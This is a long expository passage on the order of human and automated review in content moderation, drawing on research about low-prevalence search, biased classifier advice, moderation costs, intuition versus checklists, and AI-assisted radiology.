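Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other laboratory experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets when 10% or less of the displays contained one.

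Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards. The rarity of each kind of target can matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 different illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A filter-first queue could have the same weakness, because even if 15% of the flagged posts are harmful, a particular coded threat may appear in one in several thousand posts.

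*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that could produce these misses. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence before saying one is present, and they may also stop searching sooner. The first change accounts for most of the effect in earlier research, and it usually reduces false alarms as well. A reviewer who reads everything may therefore pass more harmful posts than one with a filtered queue, but also block fewer harmless ones. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

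It is less certain that moderators behave like this, because these experiments mostly involved finding an object in a picture. The closest equivalent in moderation is probably a brief violent scene in a long video or one dangerous sentence in a long chat. A single short post leaves a reviewer little to search, and the hard part is deciding whether it breaks a rule.

For decisions of that kind, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments by David Levari and others in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When people got no feedback on their answers, they expanded a category as it became rarer, including items they had previously left out. With feedback, they became stricter about what counted, as in the search experiments. Moderators seldom learn promptly whether a decision was correct, so a reviewer who rarely sees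 hate speech might start to treat ordinary rudeness as hateful.

Attempts to remove the search effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and others tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only inserting short runs of trials with many targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

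A platform could do something similar by adding old posts whose correct labels it knows. To raise the share of harmful posts in a queue of 1,000 from 1% to 10%, it would have to add 100 harmful ones. Reviewers would have 10% more posts to read but would see eleven times as many harmful posts.

### When the classifier expects too much harm

Reviewers can also misjudge what a flag means. If they hear that the classifier catches 90% of harmful outputs, they may assume that 90% of flagged outputs are harmful, when in the example 15% are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is.

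von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested how this tendency interacts with a program that has its own distorted view of what is common. They asked 46 adults in the UK, most with little medical knowledge, to decide from a list of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions made it clear that colds are very common and dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own.

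Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two programs. The researchers had trained one program on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. They then selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each, so that the two programs would be right equally often and differ only in their errors.

Participants mostly stopped following the advice of the program that favoured dengue. When their first answer was wrong and the program's was right, they switched 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced program. They were also more likely to keep a correct first answer when the program was wrong, doing so 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced program.

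Even so, participants picked up some of the program's bias. Unbalanced training doubled the odds that the advice would move people towards dengue instead of a cold. Participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice on each case, and over the 60 cases dengue became more common among these answers with the unbalanced program but less common with the balanced one. Recording a judgment first therefore doesn't fully protect a reviewer from the classifier's influence, because the reviewer has already seen its verdicts on earlier items.

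A moderation classifier could develop a similar distortion if a company trained it only on flagged posts, where harm is about fifteen times as common as in the whole set. It would then tend to flag too much, and reviewers might learn to dismiss its correct flags along with the false ones. But moderators have more experience than the people in this study, and useful classifiers are right more than half the time. The researchers also added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so that finding needs to be replicated.

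### How many reviewers a filter needs

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a filter-first system could achieve. The study sampled 540,000 original tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The samples covered eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules at the time.

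On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter's data doesn't distinguish tweets the company deleted from those users deleted, so Twitter may have removed fewer than the other 20%. After accounting for other differences, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, but hateful tweets were not measurably more likely to. The researchers also found no sign that Twitter prioritized violent or widely seen hate, though with so few hateful tweets they could have missed a modest effect.

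They then tested whether software could do better without people. The best classifier for each of the eight languages was Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for abuse. No threshold let it catch most hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, since replaced by newer OpenAI models, had the same problem. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were offensive but didn't attack a protected group, and others quoted hate speech to criticise it.

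But the scores were useful for sorting. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A reviewer reading only those tweets would find, on average, about one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 for someone reading everything.

The researchers simulated a queue based on this ranking. They multiplied each tweet's score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, which was the number of likes, replies and shares it received within about ten minutes. Reviewers started at the top and went as far down as they had time for, so the number of reviewers set the cutoff. Each reviewer read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three reviewers read every tweet, so each reviewer added about 267 tweets to the daily total. The hourly rate is the upper end of a range from an earlier account of moderators' work.

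The simulation mainly measured the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderation would prevent, using engagement as a measure of how many people see them. It used the moderator numbers that the company reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. On average across six languages, moderation would prevent 24.5% of the engagement. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German, but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

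Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take 21,665 reviewer positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Those reviewers would read about 6% of the tweets. Reading every tweet at the same rate would take roughly 370,000 positions, so a platform of this size can't have its staff judge everything before the filter runs.

Costs varied greatly by language. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German would cost about $21 million a year. Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the maximum fines, which were 10% of worldwide revenue under the UK's Online Safety Act and €50 million under the German law in force at the time. The total for all eight languages was above the 6% limit in the EU's Digital Services Act. It was below the UK's 10% limit, but not by enough to rule out chance.

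They repeated the calculation with faster reading and with one reviewer per tweet instead of three:

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Positions to prevent 80% of engagement | Share of revenue | Positions to review 80% of hateful tweets | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 13,327 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 8,885 | 5.5% |
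| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 4,442 | 2.8% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less work than finding the tweets, because most of them get little engagement. Two-thirds had none in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the total engagement.

The simulation overstates the filter's benefit because it uses engagement in the first ten minutes to rank the tweets and then counts that same engagement when measuring success. A real platform would have to predict which tweets will spread later, and it can't prevent engagement that has already happened. The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, even though the people who labelled the data agreed only moderately (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement).

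Some of the assumptions raise the cost estimate and others lower it. The estimate assumes three reviewers per tweet, which is more than many platforms use, but it includes only wages, not managers, training or software. The reported moderator numbers come from a year after the tweets, when the company had already cut staff.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the hate stayed online because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. Their results support this fairly well for English and German, where review looks affordable even if the true cost is several times higher than estimated. In Arabic and Turkish, technical limits account for much of the cost, because the classifier ranked content so poorly that reviewers would have to read far more to find the same share of hate.

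### Hours, difficulty and exposure

A filter cuts the reviewer's hours, but the remaining posts may be harder and more disturbing, so a count of posts doesn't fully describe the workload.

In the 100,000-output example, staff who read everything see all 1,000 harmful outputs over 833 hours, or about 1.2 an hour. Staff who read only flagged outputs see 900 of them in 49 hours, or more than 18 an hour. The filter reduces total exposure by only a tenth and concentrates it in far fewer hours. Over a 40-hour week, one reviewer would see about 740 harmful outputs instead of 48.

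Automatic removal reduces the amount of harmful material reviewers see. In the earlier example with two thresholds, if the company blocks the 500 highest-scoring outputs without review, reviewers see 450 harmful outputs instead of 900. Matching images against known material has the same effect. But the remaining posts are more likely to be ambiguous, such as an insult that may refer to someone's religion. These take longer to judge and people disagree about them more, so a company that assumes 30 seconds a post, based on its old unfiltered queue, will probably hire too few reviewers.

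Repeated exposure to abusive material can harm moderators. Park and colleagues cite research linking the work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Earlier studies found that blurring images or showing them in grey could make the work less distressing without reducing moderators' accuracy. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer to try a similar approach with text. It covers the name of the targeted group and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. In the full version, a moderator can click to see the original.

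The system was tested with 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had worked as moderators of some kind. Each person judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the original comments with key words marked. The other three groups saw comments with the targets covered, comments with milder phrases, or comments altered by the full system. These three groups rated the hateful comments as less severe, averaging 3.56 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.94 for the group that saw the originals.

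Participants' mood worsened and they became more tired, with no significant difference between the groups. On a mood scale from −24 to 24, the group that saw the original comments fell from 12.00 to 1.95, and the group that used the full system fell from 10.35 to −0.30. Yet 75% of those who saw milder phrases agreed that these had protected their well-being. Several described the delay before seeing the original as a chance to prepare themselves.

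Accuracy was also similar, between 75% and 80% in every group. People deleted 62% of the hateful comments with the original text and 71% with the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest drawback was that people took longer to judge the comments, 25 to 26 minutes when the system had softened the phrases compared with about 18 for the original text. For a platform, that would mean around 40% more reviewer hours.

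One session of less than half an hour is weak evidence about people who do this work for months, and groups of 20 may be too small to detect a modest benefit. Participants in the unaltered group got through more than 330 comments an hour, three times the rate in the Twitter simulation. They missed 38% of the hateful comments, even though they worked with marked words and the researchers had picked comments that made sense without the article. Speeding up review could therefore undermine the simulation's assumption that reviewers catch everything they read.

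### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the order of human and automated review most directly at the complaint stage. Under Article 20, users can complain when a platform removes their post, and people who reported a post can complain when the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

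Article 20 puts a person after the classifier, but only when someone objects. A platform can still remove a post without a person seeing it first. The article also doesn't require staff to judge complaints blind, so they may see the original score and decision before they form a view.

The Act also protects the report-first route by requiring platforms to provide a way to report illegal content and to prioritize reports from trusted flaggers. Platforms may use software to process reports if they tell the people who made them. Article 8 prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. The EU therefore allows platforms to filter all content first but has no general rule requiring it.

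Platforms must also give reasons for their moderation decisions and disclose their use of automated tools. These disclosures often reveal less about the order of human and automated review than they appear to. Park and colleagues report X's figure that 99.75% of the hate speech posts it removed in 2024 required human moderators. Even so, a classifier could have chosen which posts those moderators saw. Singh and colleagues report that the most common reason given in the EU's public database of decisions is some other violation of the platform's terms.

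The effect of legal duties depends on enforcement. German-language tweets were subject to a specific removal law in 2022, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed German hate speech no more often than hate speech in languages without such a law. They suggest this may be because earlier fines were for poor reporting and procedures, not failure to remove posts. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. A separate inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues wrote, and Meta was challenging the way the UK regulator calculates penalties under the Online Safety Act in the High Court.

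## Whether overall impressions should come before or after itemised scoring

A reviewer who works from a written policy forms an overall impression of each item, such as the nurse's sense that the water answer is dangerous, and also answers specific questions about it, such as whether the chatbot recommended a dose or left out a warning sign. The reviewer can record either judgment first, and it may influence the other much as a classifier's score could. Psychologists have argued about this order for decades, mostly in cases where no machine was involved.

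### The army interview

In the mid-1950s the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, then a young lieutenant, to design a new interview for combat recruits. In the existing interview, which Gary Klein describes in *When to Consult Your Intuition*, trained evaluators talked to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and formed a general impression of how well he would do. The army had found that these impressions predicted very little.

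Kahneman had just read a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that simple statistical formulas nearly always made better forecasts than clinicians did. Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score one trait before moving on to the next. They hated it, and Kahneman told Annie Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that one of them complained, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after scoring all six traits and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be.

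A few months later, the army could compare the scores with how the recruits had done. The new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. Surprisingly, the intuitive rating made at the end predicted as well as the average of the six trait scores and also added information. Two equally accurate measures can be wrong about different recruits, in which case combining them predicts better than using either alone. The army included both in its final score, and Kahneman believed it was still using much the same interview 68 years later.

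Kahneman thought that putting the overall impression before the itemised scores would fail because people form impressions too quickly. He told Duke that in an open interview, interviewers make up their minds early and spend the remaining time justifying their first impression, so the rest of the interview adds little. If they form an overall view only after scoring, they can base it on a lot of information, and the six scores are as independent of one another as possible. He applied the same reasoning to decisions in general. He said people often reach a conclusion first and then invent reasons for it, and he thought itemised judgments made after that were useless.

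### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* turns the army interview into a general method called the Mediating Assessments Protocol. A mediating assessment is a score for one aspect of a decision, which people record before they judge the whole. For a company board that is considering an acquisition, the method works like this:

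1. The team investigating the deal lists the handful of issues that matter most, such as cost savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the other company's managers.
2. It writes a chapter on each issue and ends the chapter with a rating of how strongly that evidence argues for or against the deal. The rating ignores how important the issue is and anything in the other chapters.
3. The board takes the chapters one at a time. Members consider each rating individually and then as a group, and either accept or change it. Nobody may comment on the deal as a whole.
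4. The chair displays all the ratings together. Only then does the board discuss the whole deal and vote.

The board can stop early if it finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. The article also advises putting decisive questions first. There's little point in scoring a new technology's cost before deciding whether it will work.

For decisions that come up often, the article recommends scoring by comparison. One venture capital firm keeps a list of founders it has met and asks whether a new one is comparable to the best few on, say, technical skill. A moderation team could compare new posts with old ones whose severity it has already settled. The firm also bans summaries of the case for investing until the committee has reviewed every rating, because a good story can bias them all.

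There is little direct evidence for the protocol. Members of the venture capital firm said it saved time and pointed to several investments where they thought it had led to a better decision, but according to the article, measurable effects would take years to assess. Most of the support comes from hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than open ones.

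### What the army comparison leaves out

MIT Sloan Management Review draws a specific lesson from the army's results, which is that delaying the overall judgment until the end of a structured process makes it much more accurate. The comparison does not establish this. Interviewers recorded their overall rating at the end in both versions:

| | Overall rating recorded first | Overall rating recorded last |
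|---|---|---|
| Open interview | Not tried | Old interview |
| Six scored traits | Not tried | New interview |

Kahneman argues that the old interviewers had made up their minds in the opening minutes. That is plausible, but the new interview changed the questions as well as the timing of the judgment. The closing rating may have improved because interviewers now had useful facts about responsibility and punctuality. To separate the two explanations, the army would have needed another group of interviewers who asked the same questions and scored the same six traits, but recorded their intuition first.

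Interviews also differ from moderation in that the evidence arrives gradually. An interviewer who waits before forming an impression has more to go on, whereas a moderator who reads a one-line post has all the evidence before making either an overall or an itemised judgment. Kahneman's worry about people who stop looking once they have decided therefore applies better to a long chat transcript, where the dangerous sentence may come near the end.

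Essay marking provides a better test of order. Markers usually give an overall score first so that the itemised scores don't influence it, which is the opposite of Kahneman's advice. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, tested this practice with 257 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Readers scored essays from 1 to 6 overall and on six attributes, including organisation and word choice. Every essay went through four procedures: overall score first, attributes first, overall score only, and attributes only.

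The two orders produced different average scores. When readers gave the overall score first, it was closer to the score from readers who gave only an overall score, so scoring the parts first had changed the overall judgment. Order barely affected agreement between readers. Two readers' overall scores were within a point of each other 96% of the time when the overall score came first and 95% when it came last, though a one-point margin is generous on a six-point scale.

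This result is weaker than the number of essays suggests. Only six of the 34 readers who gave both kinds of score scored the attributes first, so a few strict or lenient readers could account for some of the difference. Different people gave the overall-only scores, three months later and in another place. More importantly, nobody knows the true quality of an essay. Singer and LeMahieu treated the overall-only score as the standard because they wanted to keep the two kinds of score independent. An overall score that moves away from that standard after a reader has looked carefully at the parts may be more accurate.

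### Klein's reply

Klein would expect the overall score to change if reviewers scored the individual items first. He found that experienced decision-makers such as fire commanders usually recognise a familiar pattern, think of one plausible action and then imagine how it would play out. In his model, intuition comes first and analysis tests it. He argues that once someone has broken a choice into parts, the first impression "is going to be lost or at least distorted". He compares this to tossing a coin to settle a choice, where the useful part is noticing whether the result brings relief or disappointment.

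He accepts Kahneman's point that an early overall view colours the itemised scores, and thinks the right order depends on the situation. His main conditions are:

| | Start with the impression | Start with the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Long experience of similar cases | Little experience |
| Time | Too short to score each part | Enough to score each part |
| Scoring dimensions | Improvised, overlapping or incomplete | Well tested |
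| Reversibility | Easy to adjust later, like a restaurant menu | Final, like hiring someone |
| Stability | Conditions change quickly | Conditions stay the same |

Klein thinks even very experienced people might do better to score first. He also suggests delaying the overall impression if you rarely change your mind or if colleagues will want reasons, and relying more on intuition if the goals are vague. On hiring, he agrees with Kahneman, because his own gut feelings led him to choose people who turned out to be disasters and to reject others who became stars elsewhere.

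For moderators, these conditions don't all favour the same order. Moderators have seconds for each post, and slang changes faster than policies do, which favours starting with the impression. But platforms have to give users reasons for removing a post, which favours scoring first. Reversibility depends on the kind of mistake, since a platform can restore a post after an appeal but a company can't take back advice that a parent has already followed.

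Klein's best evidence for intuition comes from a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, which he and Kahneman describe in a 2009 paper. The nurses could tell that some infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers took them through specific incidents, they identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist based on the adult signs would have counted them as evidence against infection.

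### What Kahneman and Klein agreed

Kahneman and Klein's joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, resolved much of the wider dispute about intuition but did not address whether overall impressions should come before or after itemised scoring. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable clues to what will happen and they get enough practice and feedback to learn those clues. Firefighting and nursing meet both conditions reasonably well, but stock picking and long-term political forecasting do not, no matter how experienced the forecaster is.

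They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, because intuitions feel much the same whether or not they come from skill. A reviewer's certainty that a post is harmful is therefore a weak reason to trust their first reaction over the checklist. The reviewer's record on similar posts is a better guide.

Experts can also be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. A moderator might likewise recognise a spam campaign at once but judge threats poorly.

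Feedback is the hardest condition for moderation to meet. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to know which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and infected them. Moderators make less dramatic errors but seldom hear about them, so years on the job may make them confident without making them much more skilled. A company that regularly told its reviewers which decisions had been wrong would have better reason to trust their first impressions.

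### Rating first or reviewing first

A recent study of consumer ratings changed the order of judgment directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, compared people who gave a star rating before writing a review with people who wrote first. In each of three experiments, participants recalled a restaurant meal that had left them satisfied or dissatisfied and rated it from 1 to 5. The first two experiments gave these averages:

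| | Rating first | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, satisfying meal | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| Experiment 1, dissatisfying meal | 1.87 | 2.24 |
| Experiment 2, satisfying meal | 4.76 | 4.31 |
| Experiment 2, dissatisfying meal | 1.69 | 2.01 |

Experiment 1 had 219 participants. Those who rated first gave good meals higher scores and bad meals lower ones, so the gap between good and bad was about 3 points instead of 2.

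In Experiment 2, 232 participants also reported how they had reached their ratings. Those who rated first relied more on their feelings, and people who did so reported less mental effort. A statistical analysis linked that lower effort to more extreme ratings. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of order itself, because participants answered these questions after they had finished and the experiment didn't vary their effort independently.

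In Experiment 3, with 263 people, the effect was stronger for meals eaten for enjoyment than for meals eaten mainly to satisfy hunger. If the same is true in moderation, order should matter more for a post that provokes disgust than for one that breaks a technical advertising rule.

Wang and colleagues then compared about 7 million ratings from Yelp, where users rate businesses before writing a review, with about 800,000 from Letterboxd, where users write about films before rating them. Yelp's ratings clustered at one and five stars, while Letterboxd's were less spread out. This fits the experiments but adds little support, because the sites attract different people for different reasons. For example, someone may join Yelp to complain about a plumber, while a Letterboxd user may log every film they watch.

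The experimental figures also contain an error. In Experiment 1, Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, of 0.92 for ratings that averaged 4.86. On a scale of 1 to 5, the standard deviation of ratings with that average can be at most about 0.74. The published result of their significance test can be reproduced only with the impossible figure, so a misprint in the text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The corresponding figure of 0.91 in Experiment 2 is possible only if nearly everyone who didn't give five stars gave one star, which would be odd after a satisfying meal. The effect had the same direction in both experiments, but its size needs an independent check.

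Even if the numbers are right, they do not show that writing first is more accurate, because nobody knows what rating a participant's meal deserved. The higher rating is closer if the diner's considered opinion is that dinner was worth five stars, but the lower one may be closer if the diner was in a good mood and forgot the slow service.

For a moderator scoring severity from 1 to 5, the practical effect would depend on the cutoff. If the platform removes posts that score 3 or more, it removes a harmful post scored at either 4.2 or 4.9. If the cutoff is 4.5, it removes the post only at the higher score. More extreme scores could even help by separating harmful posts from harmless ones more clearly, as long as the moderator judges them correctly. When the moderator is wrong, an extreme score makes the mistake harder for a later reader to spot.

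The tasks also differ from a checklist. Writing thirty words about a meal makes people remember it in more detail, but it doesn't require separate scores for the food, service and price. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work closer to the checklist question, by Mehr and Simmons (2024), which found that rating a product's attributes first changed the overall rating that followed. Like the essay study, this suggests that an overall judgment depends partly on what people have just been asked to notice.

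### Recording the evidence before the context

Forensic scientists face a related problem. A fingerprint examiner may know that the suspect has confessed, or may have the suspect's clear print on screen while trying to make out a smudged print from the crime scene. Either could affect what the examiner sees in the smudged print.

Sequential unmasking controls when forensic examiners learn information about a case. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner studies the crime-scene mark and records its visible features and how clear they are. The examiner then compares the two. If the comparison leads the examiner to change the original notes, the change stays on record. Other people handle details irrelevant to the physical comparison, such as a confession, and either release them later or never pass them on.

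The procedure combines parts of Kahneman's and Klein's advice. The examiner makes detailed observations before reaching a conclusion, as Kahneman recommends. The examiner also records a reading of the mark before anything else can distort it, which addresses Klein's concern about intuition. The procedure resembles the provisional judgment in the X-ray study, but laboratories can use it to hold back any suggestive information, whether or not it came from a machine.

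Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes a study in which the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror tested whether fingerprint examiners would reverse matches they had made five years earlier if they saw the same prints in a different context. He concluded that unintentional bias can spoil fingerprint analysis. He has also stressed that bias toward one conclusion changes the verdict only if the evidence was already close to the threshold.

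Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested a subtler kind of context. Police use a computer system to search millions of stored prints for those most similar to a crime-scene mark. The system lists candidates in order of similarity, and a human examiner decides whether any of them match. The examiner can therefore see which candidates the computer rated most similar before comparing any prints.

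In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, 23 qualified examiners each received 160 lists as part of their ordinary work, without knowing that they were in a study. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The examiners had to compare every candidate, which produced 55,200 comparisons.

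The true match's position in the list had no clear overall effect on whether examiners recognised it. They failed to identify it 26% of the time when it was at the top, 26% when it was at the bottom, and 28% to 31% in between. The marks were deliberately of medium or low quality. But examiners spent longer on a match at the top of the list, and in quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match lower down. Position made less difference when they took their time.

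The 49 false matches clustered at the top of the lists. Of these, 37 may have been slips, such as pressing the wrong button, because the examiner had reported two or more matches in one list. The other 12 also clustered at the top. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four false matches, all with the first or second candidate, while the true match was further down.

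Four errors are very few, and position may not be their only cause. Dror and Wertheim varied the position of the true match, but the computer had already sorted the other candidates by similarity, so those near the top were also the most likely to be mistaken for a match. The finding about quick comparisons is stronger because it concerns the true match, whose position they controlled.

A second experiment widened or narrowed the range of the computer's similarity scores, with no measurable effect on the examiners' decisions. Hiding the classifier's scores from a moderation team may therefore not be enough to get a blind judgment. If software sorts the queue with the worst posts first, reviewers can infer how the classifier rated each post from its position, and the fastest reviewers may be the most affected. Shuffling the queue would prevent this, but urgent posts would then wait longer.

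### Who combines the scores

Once a reviewer has scored every item, a person can weigh the scores mentally to reach a decision (holistic combination), or a fixed formula can combine them, for example by adding them up (mechanical combination). This choice is separate from whether the overall impression comes before or after the scoring, though people often confuse the two because Kahneman's method involves both.

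The evidence on how to combine scores is much better than the evidence on whether the overall impression should come before or after them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical methods. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, there was no difference in 65, and the human was more accurate in 8.

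Formulas do well mainly because they are consistent. In one study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the test results. The formulas nearly always outperformed their clinicians. Each formula used only knowledge its clinician already had, but applied it the same way every time.

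Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021), in *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, report that hiring managers and admissions officers seldom use decision rules, even though a rule can make predictions of people's performance 50% more accurate. Many believe they can tell when a case is an exception, but research suggests that they usually can't. After watching a short video explaining the evidence, participants followed a rule more closely and predicted better, but the gain in accuracy had disappeared a month later.

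This research raises a problem for the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which drops the extensively tested scoring formula but keeps the delay before intuition, which researchers have barely tested on its own. The army added the interviewer's closing intuition to the final score, so it counted but could not override everything else. The protocol instead ends with a discussion and a vote, and MIT Sloan Management Review advises against fixed weights because executives reject them.

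But according to Kahneman and Klein, formulas need the right conditions, including an adequate list of variables, a reliable measure of success, plenty of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. A moderation policy that changes every few months may not meet these conditions.

An average would also be the wrong formula for most moderation policies. A recruit can make up for being unpunctual by being responsible, but a post that threatens someone breaks the rules even if it passes every other test, so a reviewer who finds one violation normally has to block it. This applies the block-if-either rule to checklist items and has the same drawback. If a reviewer wrongly marks each of ten items 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 9.6% of harmless posts will get at least one mark (1 − 0.99¹⁰). To keep wrongful blocks at 2%, as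 with the reviewer in the 100,000-output example, the error rate for each item would have to be about 0.2%. The total would be lower if errors clustered on the same posts, but a long checklist would still give the reviewer many chances to find a reason to block.

### A gut reaction and ten questions

Suppose the company with the health chatbot gives its nurse a checklist of ten questions on problems such as wrong doses, drug interactions and advice to avoid seeing a doctor. One is whether the answer "omits an important warning", but none is about whether the advice suits the child's age. The nurse reads the water answer and feels uneasy.

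If she has to record her impression first, she enters "unsafe" and then starts the checklist. If she answers its ten questions strictly, she finds no violations. This conflict is useful because the answer then goes to a senior clinician and the company can see that its checklist has a gap. But because she has already called the answer unsafe, she may look for a question that supports her judgment, and "omits an important warning" is vague enough. The company then still blocks the answer, but it records an ordinary violation and nobody learns that the checklist should mention age.

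If she completes the checklist first, she is more likely to answer that question with an honest "no". This order also protects answers that merely annoy her. A correct but curt reply about a fever might seem careless at first, but ten specific questions would make her check the facts before the tone could count against it. When she gives the water answer its overall rating, however, she has ten clean results in front of her, and she may decide that her unease was unfounded and pass it. The army's experience suggests that a closing impression can still add something the items missed, but the essay study suggests it won't be the same as her first impression.

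Putting the checklist first also can't delay the nurse's reaction as fully as Kahneman would like. Klein notes that in hiring, a manager can score each candidate's credentials before meeting anyone. The nurse has to read the answer before she can score the first checklist item, so she has already reacted by then, and the company can only delay her recording that reaction.

Splitting the work between two nurses could avoid the problem, with one giving only an impression and the other only completing the checklist. This would add about 49 hours of reading for all 5,850 flagged outputs in the earlier example. A random tenth would add about five hours, enough to show how often impressions and checklists disagree and which questions are missing from the checklist.

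With one nurse, the better order depends on what the company wants from her impression. If she is experienced, hears about her mistakes and works with a new checklist, she should record her impression first, because it is the best chance of catching what the checklist's writers forgot. With a new reviewer and a well-tested checklist, less is lost by scoring the items first. In either case, the company can count the impression as one more score, as the army did. It could use the checklist to decide whether an answer breaks the policy, and send the clinician any answer that passes the checklist but gives the reviewer a strongly negative impression.

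The company could also run the comparison that the army didn't. It would randomly assign each answer to one order or the other, using the same nurses and the same ten questions. A separate panel would decide which answers were dangerous without seeing either judgment.

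## Showing the classifier's verdict before or after the reviewer judges

While the nurse worked through her ten questions, only her own first impression could influence her. Most review tools can also show the classifier's verdict, and the company has to decide whether she sees it while reading an answer or only after entering her own verdict. Several experiments have varied this timing while giving all participants the same items, so they test the order of disclosure without changing the order of selection.

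### The X-ray experiment

The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues comes closest to professional review. Its 19 radiologists worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company, and each judged 33 possible findings on the same 40 X-rays. The program gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 0.60 or more.

Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles as soon as they opened an X-ray. The other eight saw them only after entering a provisional judgment on every finding.

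| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown after a provisional judgment | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 91% | 89% | – |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Absent findings marked present | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Present findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds | – |
| X-rays on which the program seemed useful | 36% | 17% | – |

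The difference in agreement is small but probably real (p = 0.04). The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and accuracy is a weak measure when so few findings are present.

The triangles give a clearer sign of influence. Radiologists who saw the output at once marked as present 20% of the findings that scored just under 0.60 and 48% of those that scored just over. In the other group, who made nearly all their judgments before seeing any triangles, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangles can't explain much of that 15-point gap, which probably reflects real differences between findings on either side of 0.60. The triangles' effect is therefore closer to the difference between the two groups' gaps, about 13 percentage points.

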